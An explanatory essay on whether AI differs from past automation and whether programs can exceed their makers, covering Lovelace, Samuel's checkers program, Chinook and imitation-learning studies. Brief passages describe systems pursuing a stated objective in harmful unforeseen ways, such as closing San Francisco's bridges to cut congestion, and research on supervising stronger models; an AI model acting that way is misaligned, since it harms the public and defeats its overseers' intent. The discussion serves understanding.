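# Is AI different from past automation, and are AI systems limited by the competence of their creators?

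## What are the two claims, and how are they connected?

Automation is the transfer of a task from people to machines or software. Economists define a task as a unit of work that goes into producing something, and they treat a job as a bundle of tasks. For example, a bank clerk counts cash, checks signatures and calms angry customers, and a machine may take over only the counting. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds software for tasks that seem to need intelligence when people do them, such as translating a letter or writing a program. Most of the current argument about AI and work concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text and computer code and can do a growing share of office work.

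Two reassurances come up repeatedly in arguments about AI. The first is that AI is another wave of automation, and that earlier waves left people with more work and better pay. The second is that a system can be only as capable as the people who made it. Someone can hold either claim without the other, and the two rely on different evidence.

The historical claim has a long record behind it. Niemietz, in *On the future of think tanks in an age of AI*, lists mechanised spinning, the power loom, the threshing machine, electrification and the computer among the great destroyers of jobs, then notes that Britain's employment rate reached a record high in 2019. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, also uses history as a guide to AI. *Youth Job Loss to AI is Overblown*, a student essay in The Harvard Salient,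 makes the case in more detail, with a precedent close to today's worry about young office workers. The dial telephone of the 1920s let callers connect themselves, and within a few years it made telephone operators obsolete, a job held by four percent of young women in the American workforce. Most of the operators learned other work and stayed employed.

The essay concedes that the new jobs tended to pay less. The Irish Times' *The speed at which AI might reduce demand for labour* (2026) describes harsher precedents. The number of handweavers fell by 96 percent after the steam loom spread, and the number of dockers in Dublin fell from 1,000 to 135 between 1960 and 1990, while the wider economy adapted and grew. So the careful form of the claim is about whole economies over long periods, and it gives little assurance that any particular worker will do well.

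Chris Gousmett, a retired information management professional in New Zealand, states the second claim plainly in the Otago Daily Times' *Is it possible that AI could outsmart humans?* He argues that an AI system can "never be more intelligent than the persons who designed it". He reasons that to build a greater intelligence, designers would first have to know what it consists of, and that they could know this only if they already had it, which is a contradiction. Ada Lovelace raised a version of this idea in 1843, about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. Gousmett supports it by describing AI as code that does what its programmers provided for. His examples are a car-park camera that can read number plates and do nothing else, and dancing robots whose makers programmed each step.

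AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, replies that people already build bulldozers that are stronger than they are and aeroplanes that are faster. This doesn't fully answer the argument, because the designer of a bulldozer understands where its strength comes from. The site's stronger objection is that evolution produced human intelligence without any ability to think ahead, so a process can produce intelligence that nobody designed and that the process itself lacks. Whether building AI is more like designing a bulldozer or more like evolution depends on how much of a system its makers write by hand.

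### Written rules and trained weights

A programmer can write the rules for a spam filter by hand. The filter might add three points if an email mentions a lottery, add two if the sender is unknown, and move anything with more than four points to the junk folder. A person had to notice and write down every rule. When spammers change their habits, the filter keeps applying the old rules until someone writes new ones.

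The programmer can also let training set the numbers. She collects messages that people have already marked as junk or genuine, and gives every word in them a weight, which starts at zero. To judge a message, the program adds up the weights of its words to get a score, s, and converts that into a probability of junk, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). While all the weights are zero, every message gets p = 0.5. If the message was junk, the right answer was 1, so the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the program raises the weight of each word in the message by a small fraction of that error, say a tenth, which is 0.05. If the message was genuine, the same rule lowers the weights. After many thousands of messages, words that appear mainly in junk have high weights, whether or not anyone suspected them, while the weights of words that appear equally in junk and genuine mail have moved back towards zero.

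The programmer still chose the form of the sum, the size of the corrections, the collection of messages and the aim of separating junk from genuine mail. But she did not set the weight of any word, and she may be unable to explain why a particular word's weight is high.

Large language models are neural networks, which stack many layers of weighted sums of this kind. They have billions of weights, few of which a person could interpret. Their developers set those weights in stages. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a large body of mostly human text, and each error adjusts the weights. This is a form of imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce the choices in examples made by others. Developers also pay for fresh examples and advice. According to CBS News' *AI is being taught how to do your job*, the company Mercor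 has assembled more than 100,000 freelancers, in fields from finance to poetry, to teach AI models what they know.

Reinforcement learning (RL) works by trial and error. The system tries something and receives a number called a reward. Training then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The reward may come from a game's score, a test that code passes or fails, or a person's rating.

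Continual learning means that a system keeps learning throughout its use and retains what it learned earlier. People do this all the time, but most models that companies now deploy do not. Tawil (2026) explains in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that a model has a limited working memory for its current task, but user feedback does not update the model itself.

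### What "limited by its creators" can mean

Gousmett's version concerns the makers' own skill at the task and is the easiest to test. The programmers and their filter can sort the same thousand new messages. If the filter makes fewer mistakes, its makers' skill at the task did not limit it.

AI systems might also be limited by their creators' skill at building AI, which is separate from their creators' skill at the tasks the systems perform. A team could lose every game to its own chess program and still be the only source of improvements to it. Yang (2026) defends this version of the claim in *Continually self-improving AI*, a Stanford University doctoral thesis, describing the capabilities of present language models as capped by their human creators, partly because training methods extend only as far as the algorithms that human researchers can discover and explore. Testing this version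 would require comparing training methods that AI systems devise with the best that researchers have found.

Yang also identifies a limit in the data, since training relies heavily on a finite stock of material that people produced. Mind Matters' *AI Ascends — But Not Above Its Teachers* (2025) makes the stronger claim that language models only recombine known ideas and cannot originate any. Showing that a system outperforms its programmers would not refute this claim. A filter trained on messages sorted by fraud investigators, for example, might outperform its programmers from the first day without ever surpassing the investigators. A proper test would compare the system with the best of the people whose work went into the data, or use problems that nobody had solved.

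Mind Matters accepts the harder of those tests, and in May 2025 it wrote that no AI had independently solved a major open problem in mathematics. According to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), OpenAI has since announced that its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. This is OpenAI's account of its own result, but if the proof holds and the models found it without human help, it meets the criterion that Mind Matters set.

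Some limits on AI systems have nothing to do with their creators' competence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on what might happen if AI systems sped up their own improvement, distinguishes gaps in the training data from the limits of intelligence itself. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn certain things, and would still be unable to predict some chaotic systems. An AI system's failure to forecast the weather a year ahead would therefore not be evidence that its creators' competence limits it.

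People's ability to judge results is a less obvious limit. Suppose the person who marks the training messages mistakes a well-forged invoice for a genuine one. The correction then pushes the weights the wrong way, but the filter's measured accuracy still looks fine because the same people mark the test messages. To find the limit, one has to check the markers' answers against an independent source, such as a bank's later confirmation that certain invoices were forged. The limit can be well above the makers' own skill, since many people can check a solution that they could never have found. It should also vary by field. According to the Korea Times column, AI has done best in areas such as coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, where feedback comes quickly and answers are clearly right or wrong, and is likely to do less well where results are slow or messy, as in curing cancer.

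The remaining possible limit is the objective that people give the system. An article from the University of Sydney argues that AI systems have no goals of their own and act on the goals people hand them. Even if that is right, it doesn't cap how well a system pursues a goal. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) made this point before language models existed in their present form. Builders assign the goal, but they don't tell the system exactly how to reach it or necessarily foresee how it will. The institute's example is an order to reduce traffic congestion in San Francisco at all costs, which a system could carry out by closing the bridges every morning. A contest of skill can't test this limit. Testing it requires cases where the stated objective differs from the intention behind it, to see which of them the system's behaviour follows. Yang, who expects AI to take over much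 of the work of research, thinks human researchers will mainly be left to choose what to optimise and what counts as progress.

### What "different from past automation" can mean

People who call AI different from earlier automation may be talking about the tasks it can do. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with today's AI could do most of what the Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it, a White House body of about thirty-five people. He bases this on experience, with almost no data, and reports that many former colleagues disliked the estimate. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who studies automation, expects far less change. In Business Today's *AI won't take your job anytime soon*, his "guesstimate" is that about five percent of jobs will change within ten years, because he thinks AI can automate simple office and cognitive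 tasks but will take longer to automate work that needs judgement and social skill.

Or they may mean that displaced workers will have nowhere to go. Tawil notes that 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940, which is the best single fact supporting the view that new work will appear. He contrasts this with a stylised case in which a shop replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and keeps one employee to watch them. Output per worker rises, employment falls, and the kiosks create too few new tasks to absorb the other three. A machine that automates only familiar tasks can have this effect, so the technology need not be novel.

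Speed also matters, because an economy that could absorb a change over two generations may fail to absorb it over five years. Acemoglu told CBS News that the present shift is unprecedented because the first phase of the Industrial Revolution took 80 years, while this one is taking place in one or two, across many sectors at once. This statement and his five percent figure seem to conflict, but both can be true if AI changes a small set of tasks very quickly. A reader who saw only one of them would misunderstand his view. Rapid change is weak evidence of wide reach, and neither shows whether people will find other work.

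### Where the two claims meet

In an automatic telephone exchange, each digit that a caller dialled moved a switch to a set position, and engineers could write out the whole procedure before they built the machine. Economists who analyse automation task by task regard this as typical of earlier machines and software, which took over work whose rules people could state. For much other work, people cannot state the rules. An experienced insurance clerk, for example, may sense that a claim is false but be unable to explain how she knows.

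When programmers had to state the rules, software could do only what they could put into words. This limit supported the historical reassurance that automation leaves work for people, since people kept some of their work because nobody could write it down. Training changes the limit because a trained system needs examples or some way to score results, rather than written rules, and offices have plenty of both.

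AI can unsettle people's jobs without outdoing them. A system that is only as good as the clerks in its training data can still take over their tasks if it costs less than they do, so the limit set by human data, even if real, protects few of them. Conversely, chess programs have beaten every human player for years with hardly any effect on employment. People's ability to judge results probably matters more for jobs, because AI is harder to train for work whose quality is slow or hard to measure, and somebody has to check that work. People would also still have to choose the objectives, though this may not require many of them.

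Continual learning bears on both claims. The telephone operators found other jobs because they could learn them, while the exchange that replaced them could only connect calls. A current language model is far more versatile than an exchange, but when a new kind of work requires knowledge that neither its training nor its working memory supplies, developers have to train it again. The Harvard Salient's optimism about young workers rests on how quickly they can retrain. A system that learned new work on the job as readily would weaken that argument and depend less on what its makers had taught it.

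## Must a program be limited by what its programmers know?

In 1843, before anyone had built a general-purpose computer, Ada Lovelace published *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, her translation of an article by Luigi Menabrea about Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. In Note G, one of the notes she added, she writes that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

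The second phrase means that someone must know how to write the instructions, but they don't need to know what the engine will produce when it carries them out. The same note sets out a procedure for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many formulas. A machine that calculates them is useful because it gives values that its operator doesn't already have.

Lovelace goes further when she denies that the engine can anticipate mathematical truths and says its role is to make available what people already know. But she then allows that preparing formulas for the engine would throw new light on parts of science. She opens the note, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full, by warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers, so she was writing to restrain enthusiasm about one design. She doesn't compare the engine's skill at a task with its programmer's.

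The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not worked out what they would do, or had done so carelessly. He attributed the view that machines cannot surprise us to the assumption that anyone who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind. His argument shows that a programmer may not foresee what her program will do, but not that the results will be any good, since programming errors can be surprising too.

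Turing also proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. The machine's teacher, he said, would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. He also compared giving a machine an idea to sending a neutron into an atomic pile. The disturbance dies away in a small pile but keeps growing in a large enough one. He asked whether a machine could behave like the larger pile, but could not point to one that did.

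### Knowing the procedure and knowing the result

Written out in full, the argument that people draw from Lovelace goes like this:

1. A program does only what its instructions specify.
2. Its programmers wrote the instructions.
3. Anyone who writes a set of instructions knows what will come of carrying them out.
4. So a program cannot produce anything that its programmers did not already know, and it cannot do a task better than they can.

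People who make this argument usually state the first two premises and leave out the third, which the conclusion needs. The third premise is false. A child who has learned long division knows every step of dividing 8,219 by 37 but doesn't know the answer until she has done it.

The same gap can exist between a programmer's skill and her program's. Suppose two players take turns removing one, three or four counters from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The programmer moves first. She sees that she must not leave four, because her opponent would take them all. Her other options are to leave five or seven. She takes three, leaving five, because this seems to bring the win closer.

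She also writes a short program with two rules. A player who faces an empty table has lost. A player who faces any other number of counters can win if at least one legal move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and otherwise loses. The program applies these rules to one counter, then two, and so on up to eight.

| Counters on the table | Player to move | Winning move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | has lost | none |
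| 1 | wins | take 1 |
| 2 | loses | none |
| 3 | wins | take 1 or 3 |
| 4 | wins | take 4 |
| 5 | wins | take 3 |
| 6 | wins | take 4 |
| 7 | loses | none |
| 8 | wins | take 1 |

With eight counters, the only winning move is to take one. The programmer made a mistake by taking three, because her opponent can then take three of the remaining five. She has to take one of the last two, and the opponent takes the other and wins. She wrote all of the program's code and none of it states the winning move, but the program plays the game better than she does.

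A defender of the argument could reply that the programmer might have found the move by applying the rules herself. With eight counters that is true, and it takes a minute. But this reply replaces what programmers know with what they could work out given unlimited time. The conclusion is then only that a program cannot produce what its programmers could never have worked out. Arthur Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, estimated that following every path through a game of checkers would involve about 10^40 choices of move, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices every billionth of a second. We would not call a person good at checkers if they needed that long to find the right move.

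### How Samuel's program learned checkers

Samuel worked at IBM and for some years studied machine learning in his spare time. To choose a move, his checkers program normally considered every legal move, every reply to each, and its own possible next moves. It looked further ahead if a capture was pending, because scoring the position halfway through an exchange of pieces would be misleading.

The search could rarely reach the end of the game, so the program scored the positions where the search stopped. Each score was a weighted sum, like the spam filter's, of features such as the advantage in pieces (with a king worth one and a half ordinary men), freedom of movement and control of the centre. The program then worked backwards, taking the highest score at its own turns and the lowest at its opponent's. If one move allows replies that lead to scores of +100 and −20, and another allows replies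 that lead to +4 and +3, the program chooses the second move, because a sensible opponent would answer the first with the reply worth −20.

Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In the simpler kind, the program stored positions it had met, together with their scores. Each stored score came from a three-move search, so if the position came up at the end of another three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, it played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

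The other kind adjusted the weights. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, but he didn't specify how much each one mattered or whether it was good or bad to have. After each turn, the program compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one. If the first score was +4 and the second +10, the first had been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in the earlier position's favour and less to the others.

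The program based each feature's weight on something close to a running average, adding +1 when the feature had pointed the same way as the correction and −1 when it had pointed the other way. A feature that agreed nine times out of ten would average 0.8. The feature with the strongest average got the largest weight, the others got proportionally smaller ones, and a feature whose average became negative began to count against a position. The program moved features that kept ranking last to a reserve list and replaced them with others.

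For practice, two versions of the program played each other, one adjusting its weights during the game and the other keeping them fixed. When the learning version won, the other copied its weights. After the learning version lost about three games, the program set that version's largest weight to zero, in case it was stuck with a poor combination that small changes could not improve.

Samuel fixed the piece-advantage term himself. He observed that if he reversed its sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning could only make it better at giving pieces away. Otherwise he chose not to add standard openings or other human advice on how to play. In the first series of 28 games, at least twenty different features ranked first at some point, and two of them returned to first place with their signs reversed. The weights came from play, and Samuel could not have written them down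 beforehand.

### How good the program was

Samuel reported that, in eight or ten hours of play, a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. The results he gives are games between two copies of the program and the opinions of people who played against it, so his claim that it outplayed him rests largely on his word. Some fairly good amateurs called the program "tricky but beatable" during the third quarter of the first series of games, and by the end it was described as "a better-than-average player". It still had not learned to win with two kings against one. Beating its author was a modest achievement, but one case is enough to refute the claim that no program can beat its author.

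The program soon had a better reputation than its play deserved. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM called one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which reprints an account by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, shows that Nealey had not played in any of the leading events and became Connecticut champion only in 1966. He lost through an elementary blunder. The program then made a serious mistake, which Samuel praised as a masterstroke in his notes on the game, but Nealey overlooked the draw it allowed him. In a rematch he won one game and drew five.

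The program also lost all eight of its games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were then playing each other for the world championship. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, date these games to 1965, and the Alberta account dates them to 1966. Samuel himself wrote in his second paper on the program, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that it still could not outplay masters, and according to Schaeffer and Lake he apologised in letters for the belief that checkers was solved. That belief persisted after his death. When Schaeffer asked in 1992 why Canada's research council had refused to fund his own work on the game, an official began by asking whether Samuel hadn't solved it thirty years earlier. The IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* also credits him with a program that played "championship level checkers".

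Schaeffer's program, Chinook, is much better evidence against the argument from Lovelace, and it didn't have to learn its weights. The team chose 25 features and weighted them by hand after long discussions with a checkers expert. Chinook's advantage came from calculation. It searched at least nineteen moves deep on average, and it had a database with the correct result of every position with eight or fewer pieces, more than 440 billion in all. Schaeffer and Lake report that it became world champion in 1994 when Marion Tinsley withdrew for health reasons after six draws, which they admit is an unsatisfactory way to win a title. But it had lost only one of its last 242 games against the strongest players in the world. Checking published openings with Chinook led to hundreds of corrections, and its analysis also revealed the mistake that Samuel had admired.

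Samuel did limit his program in another way, because it could weigh only the features he had thought of. He reported that he had been unable to define some of the concepts experts seemed to use. He had also found no satisfactory way for the program to generate its own features, as AlphaZero would do decades later. He eventually admitted that he had no idea how to make the program good enough to compete with a world champion. The program was limited by his skill at building such programs and by the computers available to him, not by his skill at checkers.

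### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), rejected the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), he used checkers programs that could learn to argue that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He wrote that after ten to twenty hours of play, the programs were markedly better than the person who had programmed them. In his view, they also showed originality in their tactics and in the weights they gave to features of the game, even though the list of features they could consider was fixed.

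Wiener granted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine's behaviour, but his main worry was that they might do so only after it had done its damage. For example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for the highest possible output might be bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, except in a rare malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified.

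Samuel said this even though his program had learned to beat him. His claim is consistent with that result if "put in" covers everything that follows from the procedure. Samuel put in the features, the method of correction and the value of extra pieces, and good weights followed from them. In the same sense, the programmer in the counters game put in the winning move, although she did not know it. But if "put in" is that broad, the claim places no limit on how well a program can perform.

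So the two men agreed about what the program could do, but disagreed about whether to call it original and, more importantly, about what its dependence on instructions implied. Samuel thought that a machine without a will of its own was no cause for alarm. But the bottle factory can ruin its owner without a will, by doing what he ordered, and Samuel's remark about give-away checkers describes the same kind of failure. Samuel had a stronger case against Wiener's claim that these programs escape the fully effective control of the people who make them. He could stop his program, look at its weights and return it to an earlier state when the learning went wrong, and he could still do all of this after it beat him at checkers.

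More than twenty years later, in comments on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) still described Wiener's later views as an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation. But he endorsed Wiener's 1952 remark that the dangers of machines come from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from any purpose of their own. The bottle factory fits that description. They still disagreed about whether people would notice their mistakes in time. People have more time to notice a mistake in a checkers program, which waits for its opponent to move, than in a factory that keeps making bottles.

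### The Lovelace test

In 2001 Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, gave Lovelace's objection its strongest modern form. They thought the Turing test rewards trickery. A machine passes the test if people who exchange typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person. For example, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Turing Test of Computer Intelligence Is Too Easy*, a chatbot called Eugene was asked how many legs a camel has and answered "Something between 2 and 4", then later gave the same answer about an ant.

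A system passes the Lovelace test if it produces something that its human designer cannot explain, even with full knowledge of the design. The system must also be able to repeat the process, which rules out a one-off hardware fault. Bringsjord was still discussing the test in 2020, in a Mind Matters podcast with Robert Marks called "The Turing Test is Dead. Long Live The Lovelace Test".

This version has an answer to Turing's point about surprise. Lifeboat Foundation's *Machines with Minds?*, which defends the test, concedes that programs often give results nobody anticipated. But a program passes only if its programmer can't explain the result afterwards. The counters program surprised its author, but it fails because she can check the table and see why taking one counter wins. Samuel's program also fails, since he could print its weights and retrace its search.

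It is unclear what counts as an explanation. When a language model writes a sonnet, its developers can describe the data and the training rule, and they can list the multiplications that produced each word. If that is enough, ordinary programs fail the test by definition, because every output can be explained this way. A poet would presumably fail too, given a complete account of the poet's nerve cells. If the developers must instead explain why the sonnet uses one image rather than another, current language models pass all the time, and even the spam filter comes close because its word weights are puzzling.

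Any output the designer can't explain would pass the test, even a mistake, unless the test also requires the work to be valuable and new. That requirement is reasonable, but the result still depends on how much the designer knows. If better tools for interpreting neural networks let the designer explain the output, the same system could stop counting as creative even though its writing hadn't changed.

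Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, objected that the original test has no clear or measurable parameters. According to R&D World, his Lovelace 2.0 test lets an evaluator set constraints for a creative work without having to judge whether the result is surprising. The new test is easier to run, but it leaves out what made the original interesting, because a system can satisfy the constraints by a method that its designers understand completely.

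Failing the Lovelace test would not make a system worse at its task. Chinook's designers knew how it chose its moves, and almost nobody could beat it. It originated something if the word means producing results that are new to people, because it found errors in published openings. If the word means acting on purposes of its own, nothing in its record suggests that it did, and it did not choose to play checkers. Its strength also does not show that it understood the game. Its database lists positions as wins, losses or draws, without reasons that a student could apply to other positions. An employer who only wants the best move does not need those reasons, but they are necessary for teaching beginners.

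## Can a system trained to imitate people outperform them?

Samuel's program and Chinook owed little of their strength to copying human moves, but language models start out by imitating people. In pretraining, a model scores better the more closely its predictions match what people wrote, mistakes included, so it seems it could at best match the people it copies. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, hold that human data limits systems in this way. Whether it does depends partly on how a system turns what it has learned from many people into a single answer.

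### What exact imitation can achieve

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes the question precise. In its setup, several experts answer the same questions, such as which move to play in a given chess position. Each expert has some probability of giving each possible answer, and each answer earns a reward. A model learns from the experts' answers, with every expert equally likely to have supplied the answer to any question. The model and the experts are each scored by their average reward over a set of test questions, and the model transcends the experts if it scores higher than the best of them.

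Their first result is that an exact imitator can never outperform the best of the experts it imitates. They assume the model has unlimited data and can fit any pattern, so it reproduces the average of the experts' probabilities. Suppose Anna plays the best move in a position 60 percent of the time and Ben plays it 40 percent. A model that copies both equally will play it 50 percent of the time, which is better than Ben but worse than Anna.

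The same holds for any number of experts and any rewards, because reward is linear in the probabilities. To get the expected reward, one multiplies each answer's probability by its reward and adds up the results. Averaging the experts' probabilities therefore averages their scores too. If there are k experts with scores R₁ to R_k, then

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k ≤ the largest of R₁, …, R_k.

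An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so the model can at most equal the best expert, and it does so only if all the experts have the same score.

### Choosing the likeliest answer

A trained model produces a probability for each possible answer, and its users usually control how one is picked with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the program draws answers in proportion to their probabilities, which is exact imitation. At a lower temperature T, it first raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This shifts probability toward the likeliest answers. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability that the program gives the single likeliest answer approaches 1.

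Suppose there are seven legal moves, and every expert plays the best one 40 percent of the time and each of the six worse moves 10 percent of the time. At temperature 0.5, the program squares the probabilities. The best move gets 0.4² = 0.16 and each of the others gets 0.1² = 0.01, for a total of 0.22. The program therefore plays the best move with probability 0.16/0.22, or about 73 percent of the time.

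Now suppose every expert prefers the same wrong move, playing it 40 percent of the time and each of the other six moves, including the best one, 10 percent of the time. The same arithmetic now favours the wrong move.

| Temperature | Chance of the best move if the experts' mistakes are scattered | Chance of the best move if the experts prefer the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact imitation) | 40% | 10% |
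| 0.5 | 73% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 98% | under 1% |
| Always the likeliest move | 100% | 0% |

In the first case, the model beats every expert as soon as the temperature falls below 1. In the second, it does worse than all of them, because they at least sometimes find the best move.

The first case needs only one expert. A player who finds the best move 30 percent of the time, and otherwise picks at random among all seven, produces exactly these probabilities. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can outperform any single expert of this kind at a low enough temperature. They also prove that low temperatures lead to transcendence only if a model that always gave the most likely answer would outscore the best expert.

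Several experts can correct one another even when each is usually wrong. Suppose each of three players finds the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise makes one particular mistake, different for each player. A model that copied one player and always chose his likeliest move would be wrong every time. But averaged over the three players, the best move has a probability of 40 percent and each mistake only 20 percent, so the likeliest move is the best one. Choosing it amounts to taking a vote among the players.

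### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks with 50 million weights on games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The networks learned to predict the next character in a written list of moves. The researchers didn't give them the board positions, the rules, or the players' ratings.

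Each network then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, losing any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 95 percent, so the network trained on players up to 1000 was far better than anyone whose games it had seen, though still far below a master. At a temperature of 1, its advantage over those players disappeared, as the theory predicts.

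Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move that the network trained on the weakest players' games might play. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that chance by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the most likely move avoids most of their blunders.

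This explanation doesn't fully fit actual chess, because a vote needs several experts to have faced the same position, and after about the fifteenth move almost every position is new. The researchers answer that the network treats similar positions alike. When they mapped its internal activity, positions clustered by which side was winning. This makes a vote across similar positions plausible, though a direct count of votes would be stronger evidence.

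The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. The researchers' explanation is that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but 1500-rated players share more of their mistakes, so they don't resemble 2000-rated players in the same way. The data gives this some support. In positions that came up more than a hundred times, the choice of moves varied most among players rated up to 1000 and least in the set that went up to 1500. But the comparison covers only three sets of games and leaves out most of the middlegame, where positions rarely repeat. A rating of 1500 might also be near the limit for a network of this size trained on lists of moves, since the two successful networks both stopped around there.

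Zhang and colleagues write that the effect consists of removing errors, and that it gives no evidence of "novel abstract reasoning" or of solutions that a human expert could not devise. This fits the view that language models only recombine what people already know, but recombination can still produce a better performance than any of the sources. A game may be better than any 1000-rated player could manage even if each of its moves is one that some 1000-rated player would have found.

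### Other ways to exceed every source

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three mechanisms by which a model can outperform the people it imitates. Skill denoising is the removal of errors. In skill selection, the model answers each question as the relevant specialist would. In skill generalisation, it combines knowledge that no single person has.

The researchers built a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts, so that they could control what each simulated expert knew. Each expert believed some of the true facts and some false ones, and wrote paragraphs to train language models.

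In the denoising test, each expert was right about 20 percent of the facts. A model trained on the writings of 100 such experts completed over 80 percent of the facts correctly. The model could outperform them because their wrong answers varied. If 100 experts name the place where someone died, about 20 name the right place and the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones, so the right place is usually the most common answer. The simulated experts made their errors independently of one another, which is the most favourable case. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20 percent.

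Selection, by contrast, can let a model outperform its sources even if it imitates them exactly. The proof that an exact imitator can't beat its best source assumes that all the experts contribute equally to every topic, but people tend to write about what they know. For example, suppose a lawyer answers 90 percent of legal questions and 10 percent of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, each scores 50 percent. If each writes half of the answers on each topic, a model that copies them also scores 50 percent. If each instead writes 90 percent of the answers in their own field and 10 percent in the other's, the model scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent.

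Abreu and colleagues prove for two experts that this kind of transcendence requires the expert who is better on a question to be, on the whole, more likely to write about it. In their simulation, the models became almost perfectly accurate with enough experts, even when each expert knew only one percent of the facts. The result depends on people writing mostly about subjects they know, which is a reasonable assumption for legal textbooks but less so for arguments on social media.

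The generalisation experiment used questions that take two steps to answer. One expert might know that a certain person died in Galadron Abyss, and another might know who governs Galadron Abyss, but neither alone can say who governs the place where that person died. The model learned all the single facts, along with 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge, to show it what such questions look like. The test used only two-step facts that required combining different experts' knowledge.

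The model got 34 percent of these questions right. Shortcuts, such as guessing the name that most often goes with the second half of the question, would have got about 20 percent. Rewriting the single facts in more varied wording raised the score to 37 percent. When the model could write down the intermediate answer first, a technique called chain of thought, it got over 60 percent. As the researchers point out, this turns the problem into selection, because the model then answers two ordinary questions in turn, and some expert knew the answer to each.

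The 34 percent is less impressive than it may look. Under the paper's theory, a model that prefers simple solutions should learn to combine facts once that takes less storage than memorising every two-step answer. The training data contained more two-step facts than there were single facts in total, so unless combining facts itself takes a lot of storage, the model should have learned the general method. It still failed on about two questions in three. However, these were small models, the largest with about a billion weights, and they had to work out the intermediate step without writing it down. Current language models usually write out their intermediate steps, so the result with chain of thought is a better guide to them.

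None of these mechanisms involves discovering something that was not in the data even in pieces, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover such discoveries.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In the experiments so far, the model learned everything about the task from its experts. A language model that learns from human ratings, however, already has a great deal of knowledge from pretraining, possibly more than the person rating its answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using models that companies have long since replaced. They wanted to know whether people could one day supervise systems more capable than themselves, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisors.

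The researchers first trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples. A much larger model, the student, learned from those labels, including the mistaken ones. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. They then measured how much of the performance gap between the teacher and this copy the student closed. If the teacher scored 60 percent, the student 70 and the copy 80, the student closed half the gap.

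The students nearly always outperformed their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of language questions, a student at the level of GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained by a teacher at the level of GPT-2, which came out four years earlier. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the figure was about 25 percent. It rose to nearly 80 percent when the training also strengthened the student's confident predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10 percent.

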